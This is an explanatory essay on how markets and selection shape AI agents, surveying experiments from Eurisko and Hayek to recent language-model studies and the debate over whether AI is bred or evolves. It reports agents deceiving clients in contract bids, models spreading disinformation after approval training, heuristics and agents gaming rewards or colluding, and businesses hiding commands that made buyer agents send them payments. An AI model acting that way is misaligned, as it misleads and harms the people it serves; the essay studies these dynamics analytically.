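Eurisko, a discovery program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980, had no conserved money. It worked with *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, some of which created and judged others. Each had a score for how interesting it was, and those with higher scores got more computing time. Miller and Drexler (1988) recount in *Comparative Ecology* that one heuristic reached the maximum score by listing itself as a creator of whatever heuristics the program judged interesting, though it had contributed nothing to them.

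Lenat limited the problem by preventing the program from changing some of the heuristics that assign scores. Miller and Drexler object that this works only if all of those heuristics are frozen, which prevents a large part of the program from improving. Banning self-reward would not be enough either, because a heuristic could pass some of its resources back to a heuristic that scored it highly and so increase that heuristic's influence. They propose that heuristics must pay for computing time in a conserved currency. Heuristics that only reward one another then run out of money, however they arrange the payments.

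### What Hayek could solve

In Hayek's main test, each problem had four stacks of coloured blocks. The agents had to make the second stack match the first by moving one block at a time among the other three stacks. They earned a reward only if the two stacks matched and the agents declared the problem done.

Baum and Durdanovic gave the agents a function that counted the correct blocks in the copy so far. After a few hundred thousand training problems, Hayek solved virtually all problems with 100-block stacks, and its best run solved almost 90% of those with 200 blocks. The population had grown to 1,000 or more agents. A few removed wrong blocks, most stacked correct ones, and others ended the puzzle. Hundreds acted in sequence on a single large problem, although the reward came only at the end.

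Without the counting function, Hayek solved problems of about 50 blocks. When the researchers added an instruction that chose at random between two pieces of code, Hayek discovered the exact function itself, but this ran so slowly that after a week it could reliably solve only 20-block problems. An earlier version in Baum (1999), *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, handled stacks of any size, but only when it was rewarded for partial progress.

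The other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried got no further than eight blocks. They ran these comparisons themselves, and the methods are now more than 25 years old, so the gap is weak evidence of how a market would compare with today's training. The versions of Hayek with broken rules are better evidence because they used the same kind of agents on the same puzzles. Cooperation disappeared when the rules for money or ownership were broken.

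Prices also rose as agents got closer to a solution. In one sliding-car puzzle, four agents bought control in turn for about 6.7, 7.4, 9.2 and 13.7 units, and the last agent then received a reward of 13. It had overpaid slightly but was making money on other puzzles.

Hayek solved only 15 of the 40 sliding-car puzzles across all its runs, and never more than nine in one. It learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube and then stopped improving, because the next useful sequence of moves was too long to find by mutation. Prices were useful for choosing which agents to keep, but not for creating better ones. The researchers also let some agents specialise in creating others and earn a share of the profits those new agents made. These specialists learned to create better offspring than random mutation did, but they used so much computing time that the system did no better overall.

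Baum and Durdanovic believe that Hayek answers an open question about how to make self-reproducing programs cooperate like a multicellular organism. Hayek shows that parts can work together in long chains without collective-level selection. Unlike a body's cells, though, a Hayek agent never sacrifices itself for the others, because it has to earn at least as much as it spends. Useful work would therefore disappear from the system if no later agent paid for it and the world did not reward it.

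### Markets compared with ecosystems

Miller and Drexler argued in 1988 that the rules of a market favour cooperation more than those of a biological ecosystem do. An animal can take another's body by force, so predators evolve better weapons and prey evolve better defences. Trees also compete wastefully, spending energy on tall trunks to take light from their neighbours, although low-growing plants could share the same light.

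In a market without theft, anyone who wants something must offer its owner something in return. Sellers still compete, but by trying to be more useful to buyers, so those who cooperate well with their customers tend to succeed.

This argument requires several conditions:

- No participant can take another's property, which software can enforce by keeping each program's data out of the others' reach.
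- Only an authorised mint can create currency, and trade conserves it.
- No participant can trade under another's name, so that buyers can recognise those who cheated them before.

Even then, sellers can cheat by not delivering what they promise. Miller and Drexler expect buyers to become wary and drive out dishonest sellers, much as tit-for-tat drives out defectors in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Buyers who seldom meet the same seller would need agencies that track reputations. *CoopEval* later tested a similar use of reputation with language models, and it was the least effective of the paper's added rules.

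Miller and Drexler also accept that their rules do not prevent monopolies, economic crashes or the undersupply of *public goods*, which benefit even those who do not pay for them. They call many of their conclusions hypotheses to be tested. Some of their support is indirect, such as their observation that ecology textbooks map who eats whom while economics textbooks map who trades with whom. That difference may reflect what each field chooses to study.

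Their comparison is also with ecosystems, not bodies. They mention animal cells as a case where partners became so closely linked that biologists now count them as one organism. The cells of a body cooperate more fully than traders do, and without prices.

### Auctions among agents that learn

Hayek relied on bankruptcy to remove agents that bid badly, and no one had proved that its auctions would lead to the best result for the whole system. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) designed an auction for which they proved something close to this. Each of their agents learns how much to bid to maximise its own profit.

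In Hayek's kind of auction, an agent that values a position at 9 gains by bidding less, perhaps 7.5, if it expects its best rival to bid 7. If that guess is wrong, a less useful agent may win control. Chang and colleagues used a *Vickrey auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding lower cannot reduce the price an agent pays if it wins, and may make it miss a profitable purchase, so an agent does best by bidding what the position is worth to it.

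This means the accounts don't balance. In their scheme, the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays the second highest, so if the bids are 9 and 7, the seller receives two units more than the buyer pays. Agents can then trade on inflated values. The researchers therefore gave every agent a clone that valued each position as the original did. The two highest bids are now both 9, so the buyer pays what the seller receives.

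Chang and colleagues prove that when every agent bids the true long-run value of its action, no agent can gain by changing its bid, and the system as a whole acts optimally. Agents that are still learning may not reach this state. In the experiments, a version that conserved money performed best, both for the whole system and for its agents.

In this design, clones keep each other's bids honest by competing for the same work, whereas genetically identical cells help one another.

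### An economy of language-model agents

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Hayek with language-model agents. All the agents in an economy run on one model whose weights never change. They differ in their prompts, which specify when each agent should offer to act and what it should do. The highest bidder acts and pays the previous winner, as in the bucket brigade.

Agents pay rent between tasks, and the program removes any that run out of money. New agents get altered versions of the richest agents' prompts or corrected versions of unsuccessful ones. A new agent bids slightly more than its rivals the first time it can act, which guarantees it one trial. Its bid stays fixed after that.

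Each agent could do only part of a task. On competition mathematics problems, a small Llama model acted as planners, executors and verifiers with strict length limits. Accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0% at best, with a mean of 43.9%. A single agent without those limits scored 51.9%, so the market did worse on average.

On financial research questions, where each agent had only one of four tools, the market did better:

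| Version | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single agent with all the tools | 45.0% |
| Full market | 52.5% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% |
| Without varied copies of rich agents | 33.5% |
| Without corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% |

The test had 20 questions, so removing the auction lowered the average score by less than one correct answer. Replacing and rewriting agents seems to have mattered much more than how the market assigned turns.

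Qi and colleagues also added one agent that could use all the tools, to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly and then fell back to a single copy, while some specialists increased to between five and eight copies.

An agent whose bids consistently exceed what its actions earn will provably go broke, under assumptions such as stable payoffs. The proof does not extend to agents that collude, because payments within a group leave its total wealth unchanged. Suppose two colluding agents buy a new problem for 2.5 when an honest agent would have paid 2. They sell it back and forth at 20, so nobody else can afford it, and then collect 3 for a poor solution. Together they gain 0.5 before rent, although honest agents would have earned 10 from the same problem.

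A colluding group can survive if its outside income covers its outside costs. Qi and colleagues conclude that collusion makes the group the unit of selection. Its members may then cooperate closely while the whole system does worse, as cancer cells may cooperate within a tumour.

### Who enforces the rules

Hayek's agents could not steal because their programming language gave them no way to. They could inspect and move blocks, do arithmetic, repeat or choose between steps, and end a puzzle. A separate program, which they could not change, ran the auction and recorded each agent's wealth. A language-model agent that can run code and edit files has no such limit unless its owner blocks its access to the accounts.

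Miller and Drexler compare the rules of a software market to laws of physics, which participants cannot break. The comparison holds only if the code enforces the rules correctly, and Hayek's code had bugs that created money. Random mutation and selection found these bugs even though the agents had no plans and no knowledge of the code that ran the market. Agents that can read code could look for such bugs deliberately.

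The designer also decides what earns a reward from the world. Miller and Drexler want this reward to come from outside the market, ultimately from the people who use its results. All the agents, including those that judge others, can then keep changing. Lenat had to keep the judges fixed, whereas a market designer has to protect only the accounts, the trading rules and the source of the reward. As with any team score, a reward that poorly measures what the owner wants will direct all the agents towards the wrong result.

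Someone must also choose rules that work. Miller and Drexler point out that Lenat's frozen heuristics evolved in a sense, because he altered them himself and gave more computing time to the versions of Eurisko that looked promising. This was a form of collective-level selection, done by hand on whole programs. Baum and Durdanovic also compared whole economies under different rules, although they started from a theory about which rules should work.

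Miller and Drexler consider letting the rules evolve. They see a problem with giving each agent a vote, since agents could gain votes by creating useless copies of themselves. They prefer to let agents choose among competing markets with different rules. This would be selection among whole markets, but it would favour rules that attract agents, and an agent might prefer a market that rarely checks its work.

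A single owner can avoid this by choosing the rules based on the whole system's results. In the companion paper *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler argue that markets particularly suit open networks, in which programs serve different owners with different goals. No single owner there can impose rules on everyone else's agents.

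## Markets that select among language-model agents

Customers on an open network select among agents individually, because agents that lose money tend to disappear and those that make money attract imitators. No single owner can select the agents as a team. Pilgrim and colleagues simulated a very simple market of this kind, in which the agents never traded or communicated with one another.

### Paying for answers

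Each run had 20 agents, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompts, the instructions that a model reads before each task, so the prompt was the only source of heritable variation. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). The researchers switched off the model's extended reasoning, so an agent could work through the calculation only in its reply.

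An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The two markets then differed in what they charged for:

- In the accuracy market, an agent paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer.
- In the token market, it paid 1 unit for each *token* it wrote. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes.

The program removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. It picked one of the five most profitable agents, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation, and gave the new prompt to a replacement. Neither the agents nor the rewriting model had access to the payment rule. The agents also got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so individual agents could not adapt to the market, and only the mix of prompts in the population could change.

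If an agent is right a share *a* of the time and writes *t* tokens per answer, its average profit per round is:

Accuracy market: 100 − 500(1 − a)

Token market: 100 − t

An agent therefore has to be right 80% of the time to break even in the accuracy market, while in the token market its accuracy makes no difference to its profit. The table shows averages over ten runs of each market, along with ten runs without selection:

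| | Accuracy market | Token market | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first to last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Founding agents (of 20) with descendants at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

By the end, the token market's agents were wrong nine times out of ten. One of their prompts began "You are a silent calculator", and another included "Silence is mandatory". Prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and check calculations.

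In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder. Their close relatedness did nothing for the customers.

### Correlated traits

The token market charged for length but also changed accuracy, because length and accuracy are *correlated traits*, meaning that they share a cause and so change together under selection. A language model is more likely to get a long multiplication right if it writes out the steps, which uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was about as strong in the runs without selection, so it came from the model and not from either market.

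The Price equation shows how selection on one trait changes the other. Suppose, as a simplification, that an agent's fitness W falls steadily with the number of tokens it writes, so that W = k − bt, where k and b are positive constants. The change in average accuracy that selection causes is then:

Cov(W, a) = Cov(k − bt, a) = −b Cov(t, a)

Accuracy is not in the fitness formula, but selection for short answers still lowers it because agents that write more tend to be more accurate. In Griffing's second explanation for the commercial hens, selection for egg production similarly increases harm to cage mates because hens that lay more eggs tend to do more harm.

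Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because researchers already knew that working through a problem in writing improves accuracy. Buyers may not be able to foresee other correlations. Pilgrim and colleagues mention a case in which training models to write insecure code made them misbehave on unrelated tasks.

### What happened without selection

As in the donor game, the way the model rewrote prompts could have changed the population without selection. To measure this effect, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a version with no payments. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen agents.

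Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but the change was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running 12 tests (p = 0.039 before correction, 0.117 after). Ten runs are too few to rule out a real drift, and Claude may simply tend to write more careful instructions each time it revises a prompt.

The accuracy market rose from 37% to 94%, finishing significantly above the runs without selection, but only by 27 points. Without those runs for comparison, the whole rise would have looked like the effect of selection. Drift may explain less of the rise than this comparison suggests, because the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 agents per round, so its prompts were rewritten far fewer times than those in the runs without selection.

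The evidence for selection is stronger in the token market. It replaced almost exactly two agents per round, as the runs without selection did, but finished 57 points lower than those runs. If rewriting tends to raise accuracy, selection must also have offset that tendency.

Buyers in the token market never rejected a wrong answer, even though they hadn't asked for one. Most customers would soon notice a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor performers are less likely to survive where buyers check the work, and expect the problem mainly where nobody can or does check.

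No market in the study charged for both errors and tokens. If both charges had applied, the accuracy market's final agents would have lost about 373 units per round and the token market's about 510. A large enough fine for errors can therefore outweigh the savings from short answers, but only if someone detects the errors.

### Bidders that rewrote their own instructions

Competition can also change agents without replacing any of them. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents compete for a client's contract in 50 scenarios. In one scenario, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for no more than $5,000. One bidder can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500.

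GPT-4o played the client and saw only what the bidders said. It also played an auditor, which compared each bidder's claims with the true details. An agent rewrote its own instructions only once, after reading a session's transcript and result and considering why it had won or lost.

The table gives the range across six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, when their instructions did not mention deception:

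| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| False claims per session | 3.0–3.6 | 3.4–3.9 |
| Turns containing a false claim | 36–64% | 48–78% |
| Contracts won | 2–10% | 20–48% |

The agents were already making false claims in most sessions before revision, although Ying and colleagues describe the result as the spontaneous emergence of deception. Revision slightly increased the number of false claims and spread them over more turns. The agents also won far more often after revision, but their starting win rates are hard to interpret because no bidder won more than 12% of contracts in the first tests, even though the client was instructed to choose one of the two bidders.

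The researchers also call deception an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, meaning that a population using it can resist a few agents using a different strategy. Their experiment cannot show this, because it had no population in which successful agents spread. Each agent learned from its own experience, much as a reinforcement learner does.

In a smaller test with ten scenarios and three models, Ying and colleagues guided the revision. One version told agents to win by being the best option and not to lie, because getting caught would ruin their reputation. The agents' basic instructions still allowed them to misrepresent themselves.

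When instructed to be honest, agents made false claims in about 40% of turns, compared with as much as 82% without the instruction. But Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session with the instruction, compared with about 3.7 without it. Ying and colleagues interpret this increase as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires. However, they define the measure as a count of false claims, so these agents made more false claims but concentrated them in fewer turns.

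The researchers then tested the revised instructions in nine new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won every contract when the revisions had encouraged deception. Qwen won 67% when they had encouraged honesty, and agents with their original instructions won 11% to 22%. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers to new situations better than honesty, but for Qwen the difference between the two was three scenarios out of nine.

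The arena's design also favoured lying. The client could not check any claim, and lying never hurt a bidder's reputation, despite the warnings in the instructions. In the online shop example, an honest bidder had to admit that it would miss either the deadline or the budget.

### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed the models' weights instead of their instructions. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed both models to stay truthful.

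For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. One method then trained the model to produce the winning message and discarded the loser, so selection acted on messages within one model's training. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the simulated people thought of each message.

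After text feedback, the trained models beat their untrained versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons, where 50% is a tie. GPT-4o checked the messages for five kinds of problem:

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
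| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media: encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten figures rose. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which became less common. El and Zou report mostly relative changes, which look much larger than the absolute ones. For example, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189% in relative terms but only about three percentage points.

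The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama trained with text feedback and the second from Qwen trained with the simpler method.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by demographic details such as age and income instead of by biographies. The trained models again won more often. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populist rhetoric by 19% in relative terms. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Training for approval therefore made some kinds of harmful behaviour more common, but the kinds depended partly on the audience.

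Human raters preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The gain in persuasion therefore carried over to people. False claims may not have caused it, because most of the pitches contained none. The raters never received the product. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might reduce the harm.

### Whole systems and separate components

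In all three experiments, the buyer judged a single agent's work or offer. But agent systems have several parts, and how competition affects the way those parts behave toward one another depends on what customers buy.

Suppose one search agent finds the right documents 90% of the time and another 60%. Two companies each build one of them into a product whose other parts work perfectly, so customers choose between a product that works 90% of the time and one that works 60% of the time. The better product gains sales, and its parts succeed together. If the company keeps or copies its design as a unit, no part can spread by exploiting the others. Competition between companies then acts as collective-level selection and favours systems whose parts cooperate.

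Suppose an orchestrator hires search agents separately from a public directory, and the weaker of two agents wins 70% of the jobs because of its flattering description. If the system succeeds 60% of the time with the weaker agent and 90% with the better one, its overall success rate is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 90% = 69%. The weaker agent earns more than twice as much as the better one, although the system would do best without it. Winning jobs this way is defection, and competition rewards it because each agent's income depends on winning its next contract.

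Buying components separately need not have this result. If the orchestrator paid each component for what it added to the final output, the better search agent would earn more. Such accurate credit prevented defection in the mixed robot teams, and prices can provide it in markets inside a single program, such as Hayek. The problem arises when the buyer chooses components by something other than their contribution.

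Buying whole systems does not guarantee a good product either. It aligns the parts with whatever customers pay for, and customers in the token market paid for short, wrong answers. A company that sells a finished system may also hire some components from outside, but it has a reason to test them because, unlike a distant customer, it loses sales when one fails.

This comparison is an argument from the theory of selection. Pilgrim and colleagues, Ying and colleagues, and El and Zou did not compare markets for whole systems with markets for components.

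### What wins a component its next job

Researchers have tested one step of the argument, which is whether agents choose components for reasons unrelated to how well they work. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a request and two tools, such as functions that look up data, that differed only in their descriptions. When the researchers added to one description that the tool was the most effective and that models should call it whenever possible, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used that tool more than seven times as often as the other. Combining several such edits raised the ratio to more than eleven.

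Because the tools were identical, these choices did not make the result worse. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested cases where the choice mattered and preregistered the main experiments. In each trial, GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-5.4-mini chose between two tools. Adding four kinds of praise to a tool's description raised its share of choices by about 43 percentage points. A verifiable specification helped a tool no more than one superlative did.

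In some trials, the praised tool could not do the task. For example, one tool handled files of up to 5 MB, but the task involved a 300 MB file. Praise raised the share of trials in which nano picked a tool with too low a numerical limit from 16% to 51%, and raised mini's share from 0% to 21%. Neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise. Wang separated the two kinds of limit only after collecting the data, and the main results cover just two small models.

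Whether an agent chooses a business can depend as much on how fast the business responds as on how it describes itself. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors and negotiated with the businesses' agents. The customers' agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a business could gain more by answering faster than by improving its offer.

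In these experiments, a component or seller won work it did not deserve, and this sometimes harmed the system. The experiments do not show such components taking over a market, because the researchers wrote the descriptions and set up the sellers themselves, and no seller went bankrupt or was copied. The claim that they could take over relies on combining these results with those of Pilgrim and colleagues, who showed that a payment rule can transform a population within 25 rounds.

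### Deception that buyers can detect

The main reply to this argument is that buyers and developers can also select against deception. Buyers stop dealing with sellers they catch lying, and developers test models and retrain those that lie. *Magentic Marketplace* offers some support. Some businesses advertised fake awards, invented reviews or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others hid commands to the customer's agent in their descriptions. These tactics barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much more vulnerable, and hidden commands often got them to send all their payments to the businesses using this tactic.

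Stronger buyers may therefore make crude deception much less rewarding. But buyers that resisted false claims did not necessarily choose on quality. Under some conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time.

The reply also depends on how often buyers detect a lie. Suppose a false claim brings a seller a gain G if it goes unnoticed and costs it L in lost business if the buyer discovers it. With a probability of detection d, lying pays on average when:

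(1 − d)G > dL, or d < G / (G + L)

If the gain is 10 and the loss is 40, lying is profitable whenever buyers catch fewer than one lie in five. Better detection removes the lies buyers can catch but gives sellers no reason to avoid the others. Ying and colleagues effectively set both the detection probability d and the loss L to zero, so we can infer little from their result about markets where sellers have reputations to lose.

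Buyers probably have more trouble detecting dishonest agents when they hire each agent separately. A customer can see that a report is wrong without knowing which of five agents caused the error, so a dishonest agent may keep its reputation. If one company sold the whole system, the customer could blame that company, which would have to find the fault or lose the sale.

Buyers can also make it easier to compare tools fairly. Wang found that nano chose the capable tool in 88% of the trials with numerical limits when a directory listed each tool's limits in separate fields and left out the sales text, compared with 49% when the limits appeared in prose beside praise for the weaker tool. In earlier exploratory tests, four of five models chose a heavily advertised tool 26 to 34 percentage points less often when it was labeled "Sponsored". A general warning that some tools were commercial partners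 affected only one model.

Developers can act before an agent reaches the market, and their control over which models get copied is central to the argument that AI agents are domesticated. El and Zou encountered one such control when OpenAI rejected their attempt to train GPT-4o-mini through its service because the job involved election content. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract attention on social media.

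## The dispute over whether AI agents are bred or evolve on their own

Animal breeders also control which individuals reproduce, and over many generations this has made dogs and cattle easier to live with. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argued in 2025 that people breed AI in much the same way, so competition between AI systems need not make them selfish. In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher disputed this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Boudry replied in the same journal, and the three answered him in July.

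In this exchange, "selfish" usually means spreading at people's expense, because the argument is mostly about whole AI systems and the people who use them. But control over copying matters just as much among the agents inside a system. An owner who decides which agents to copy can refuse to copy any that exploit their teammates. If nobody controls the copying, an agent that gets itself copied will spread even if it harms the system.

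### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, is about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. It distinguishes two ways this could happen. In a *breeder scenario*, people set the criteria of success and control copying. In an *ecosystem scenario*, success is whatever leads to more copies in an open environment.

Current methods are a form of breeding. Developers already use variation and selection to improve prompts, models and learning rules, and AgentBreeder uses them to search over team designs. In each case, people choose the test and can stop the program.

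Müller and colleagues argue that in the ecosystem scenario, selfish behaviour is the default once copying, inheritance, variation and selection are all present, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. Such an environment favours helping others only if the help leads to more copies of the helper's own traits.

They also argue that a selfish replicator does not need to be intelligent. The rabies virus, for example, changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. A replicator can also do great harm without attacking anyone. When cyanobacteria began to release oxygen through photosynthesis, they made much of the planet hostile to the microbes that had lived there before.

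### Parasites in a computer's memory

Their main evidence from computing is Tierra, a program that the ecologist Tom Ray wrote more than 30 years ago. It set up a virtual computer inside a real one and filled its memory with small programs that copied themselves. The copying sometimes introduced errors, which later copies inherited. The programs competed for memory and processor time, and Ray gave them no score to maximise.

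*Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* and The Brighter Side of News describe what evolved:

1. Shorter programs spread first, because they took less time to copy.
2. Parasites appeared. They had lost the instructions for copying and used those of neighbouring programs instead.
3. Some hosts evolved resistance to the parasites.
4. Hyperparasites evolved that exploited the parasites in turn.
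5. Programs appeared that cooperated with one another to reproduce.
6. Cheats invaded the cooperators.

Parasites can spread without taking over because they depend on hosts to reproduce. Suppose a host is 80 instructions long, 40 of which do the copying, and every instruction takes the same time to copy. A parasite without those 40 can make two copies in the time a host makes one, but only when a host is within reach. If a host is within reach a share *h* of the time, the parasite makes 2*h* copies for each of the host's. It reproduces faster than the host when *h* is above one half and slower when *h* is below it. As parasites multiply, hosts become harder to find, so *h* falls and the parasites lose their advantage.

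Tierra is good evidence that individual-level selection can produce exploitation even among very simple programs that nobody designed to exploit one another. Cooperation also evolved there, but it was later challenged. The programs reproduced one at a time, so a group of cooperators could not reproduce as a unit, as a body does.

However, Ray chose the rules of this world, which let programs use one another's code. Avida, a later system, kept each program in its own protected memory and rewarded it for performing logical tasks. Conflict still evolved in Avida, and in experiments with hosts and parasites it repeatedly led to more complex functions. Protecting memory therefore prevents one kind of theft but not all exploitation.

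Avida's designers also had trouble enforcing their rules. Its creator, Chris Adami, recalls in *Digital Evolution* that early versions sometimes evolved in strange directions overnight because of programming errors. The agents in Hayek similarly exploited bugs that created money.

### Does competition between companies count?

According to an older argument, competition between developers is enough to make AI selfish, even without an open ecosystem. In *Introduction to ML Safety*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2024) argues that natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. He concludes that future AI agents will have selfish tendencies, which will weaken human control.

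Hendrycks argues that AI development involves natural selection, using three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some leave more copies because of their differences, and the copies inherit those differences. AI systems seem to meet all three, since they differ, some are more successful, and developers carry features of the successful ones into later systems. Hendrycks adds that animals evolve altruism mainly towards relatives or partners that can repay them, and he expects neither kinship nor reciprocity between people and much more advanced AIs.

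An essay published by Ethical Psychology (2023) makes a similar case using businesses. Most companies obey the law, but if stealing trade secrets is very profitable and hard to detect, a company that steals them will probably outperform one that doesn't. The essay also counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves someone jobless, even without intent to harm. That definition is too broad to be useful here, because an AI that does a job exactly as its owner asked may put someone out of work without defecting against the owner or the other agents in its system.

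In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Processes that meet these minimum conditions can differ greatly in how closely they resemble natural selection in the wild. They borrow this idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who compares evolving populations by features such as how accurately they copy traits and how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics.

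AI development differs from evolution in the wild. Animals inherit most of their traits from one or two parents, whereas AI companies borrow ideas from many competitors at once. Wild populations usually change in small steps, but engineers can replace a whole design. Most importantly, engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it.

Müller and colleagues see some of these differences as reasons for concern. Bacteria that borrow genes from other lineages can become resistant to an antibiotic without waiting for the right mutation. AI systems could similarly combine parts of different models, pass on what they have learned, and use public code to design improvements. Such evolution may be less like Darwin's textbook case, but it could be much faster. Whether it is more dangerous depends on who directs the changes and for what purpose, so it can't be judged by its resemblance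 to wild evolution alone.

### Domestication by many hands

Boudry writes in Human Progress that an animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction. People decide which dogs breed, and they usually kill a dog that attacks someone or stop it from breeding. House cats are only partly domesticated because many choose their own mates. A domesticated animal becomes *feral* if it escapes and reproduces without human control.

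By this standard, Boudry and Friederich regard current AI as domesticated. Companies, regulators and customers mostly want helpful, obedient systems, so competition between companies can favour those traits. Natural selection in the technical sense may be at work, but it acts through the choices of people who can foresee some of the consequences.

Müller and colleagues object that this assumes central control. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, alter them and pass on the result. The original developer might select for obedience, but a social media platform could then select for engagement, and a criminal for skill at hacking. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that selection by many separate people is still breeding, as when medieval farmers created crop varieties without a central programme. He adds that people who want different things are likely to produce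 many kinds of AI, much as dog owners produced many breeds, which makes it less likely that all AIs will become selfish.

That reply works only if the breeders' aims differ. Customers with very different tastes may still all prefer a cheap answer or a flattering description, and that shared preference will push every lineage in the same direction. Customers don't have to intend the outcome either. Buyers in the token market run by Pilgrim and colleagues, for example, never asked for wrong answers.

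Boudry accepts that people may breed harmful AIs. He compares them to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive, and blames the companies' wish for profit. He thinks calling such AIs selfish is as misleading as saying that a poodle's genes manipulate people into finding it cute. The disagreement is partly about words, since an addictive or deceptive agent does the same damage under either description, but it matters for the remedy. A law or a change in payment can remove the incentive if people's choices sustain the harm, whereas if the agents copy themselves, someone has to find and stop them.

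### What selection acts on

Eric Drexler, who co-wrote *Comparative Ecology* in 1988, makes a more technical objection to evolutionary arguments about AI. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes him as saying that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". Drexler also points out that one AI system may use dozens of models, each started for a brief task and then shut down, leaving no lasting unit that could benefit from survival.

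Boudry uses this to argue that language models do not deceive in the biological sense. A moth whose wings mimic another species does not know it is deceiving anyone, but the genes for the mimicry leave more copies because the mimicry works. A language model's future copies do not depend on whether it succeeds in misleading someone while in use. Its false statements instead reflect the human writing it learned from, in which characters often lie.

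Drexler's description fits most training well. But developers can easily create the missing connection, as El and Zou did when they trained models on the messages an audience preferred. A market can create it too, as the bankruptcies in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment showed.

Natural selection can act on short-lived organisms because their genes outlast them. A prompt or set of weights could likewise persist through many short-lived agents if their success determined whether someone reused it. Drexler's argument therefore works better as a description of how developers usually train models than as a reason to think that selection on agents cannot happen.

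### Is the Darwin Gödel Machine a breeder?

Researchers built the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025 to improve agents that write software. It keeps an archive of agents, each of which is a piece of code. The program picks one as a parent, uses a language model to create an altered version, and tests that version on programming problems. A new agent that does well can later become a parent. Altering an agent also requires writing code, so agents that are better at writing code may also be better at improving agents.

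Müller and colleagues describe the machine as a step towards the ecosystem scenario, because it explores without a fixed end point and improves its own improvement process. Boudry disagrees. The researchers chose the two sets of problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and scores on them largely determine which agents have descendants. None of the agents copy themselves outside the experiment.

The two sides emphasise different parts of the process, which a comparison with other cases separates:

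| Case | Source of changes | What decides which are kept | Who controls copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeding | Mutation and mating | Breeders' preferences | Breeders |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model that rewrites code | Scores on chosen tests | The researchers' program |
| Downloadable models | Users who retrain or combine them | Preferences of many users | Anyone with a copy |
| Tierra | Copying errors | Number of copies left | The programs themselves |

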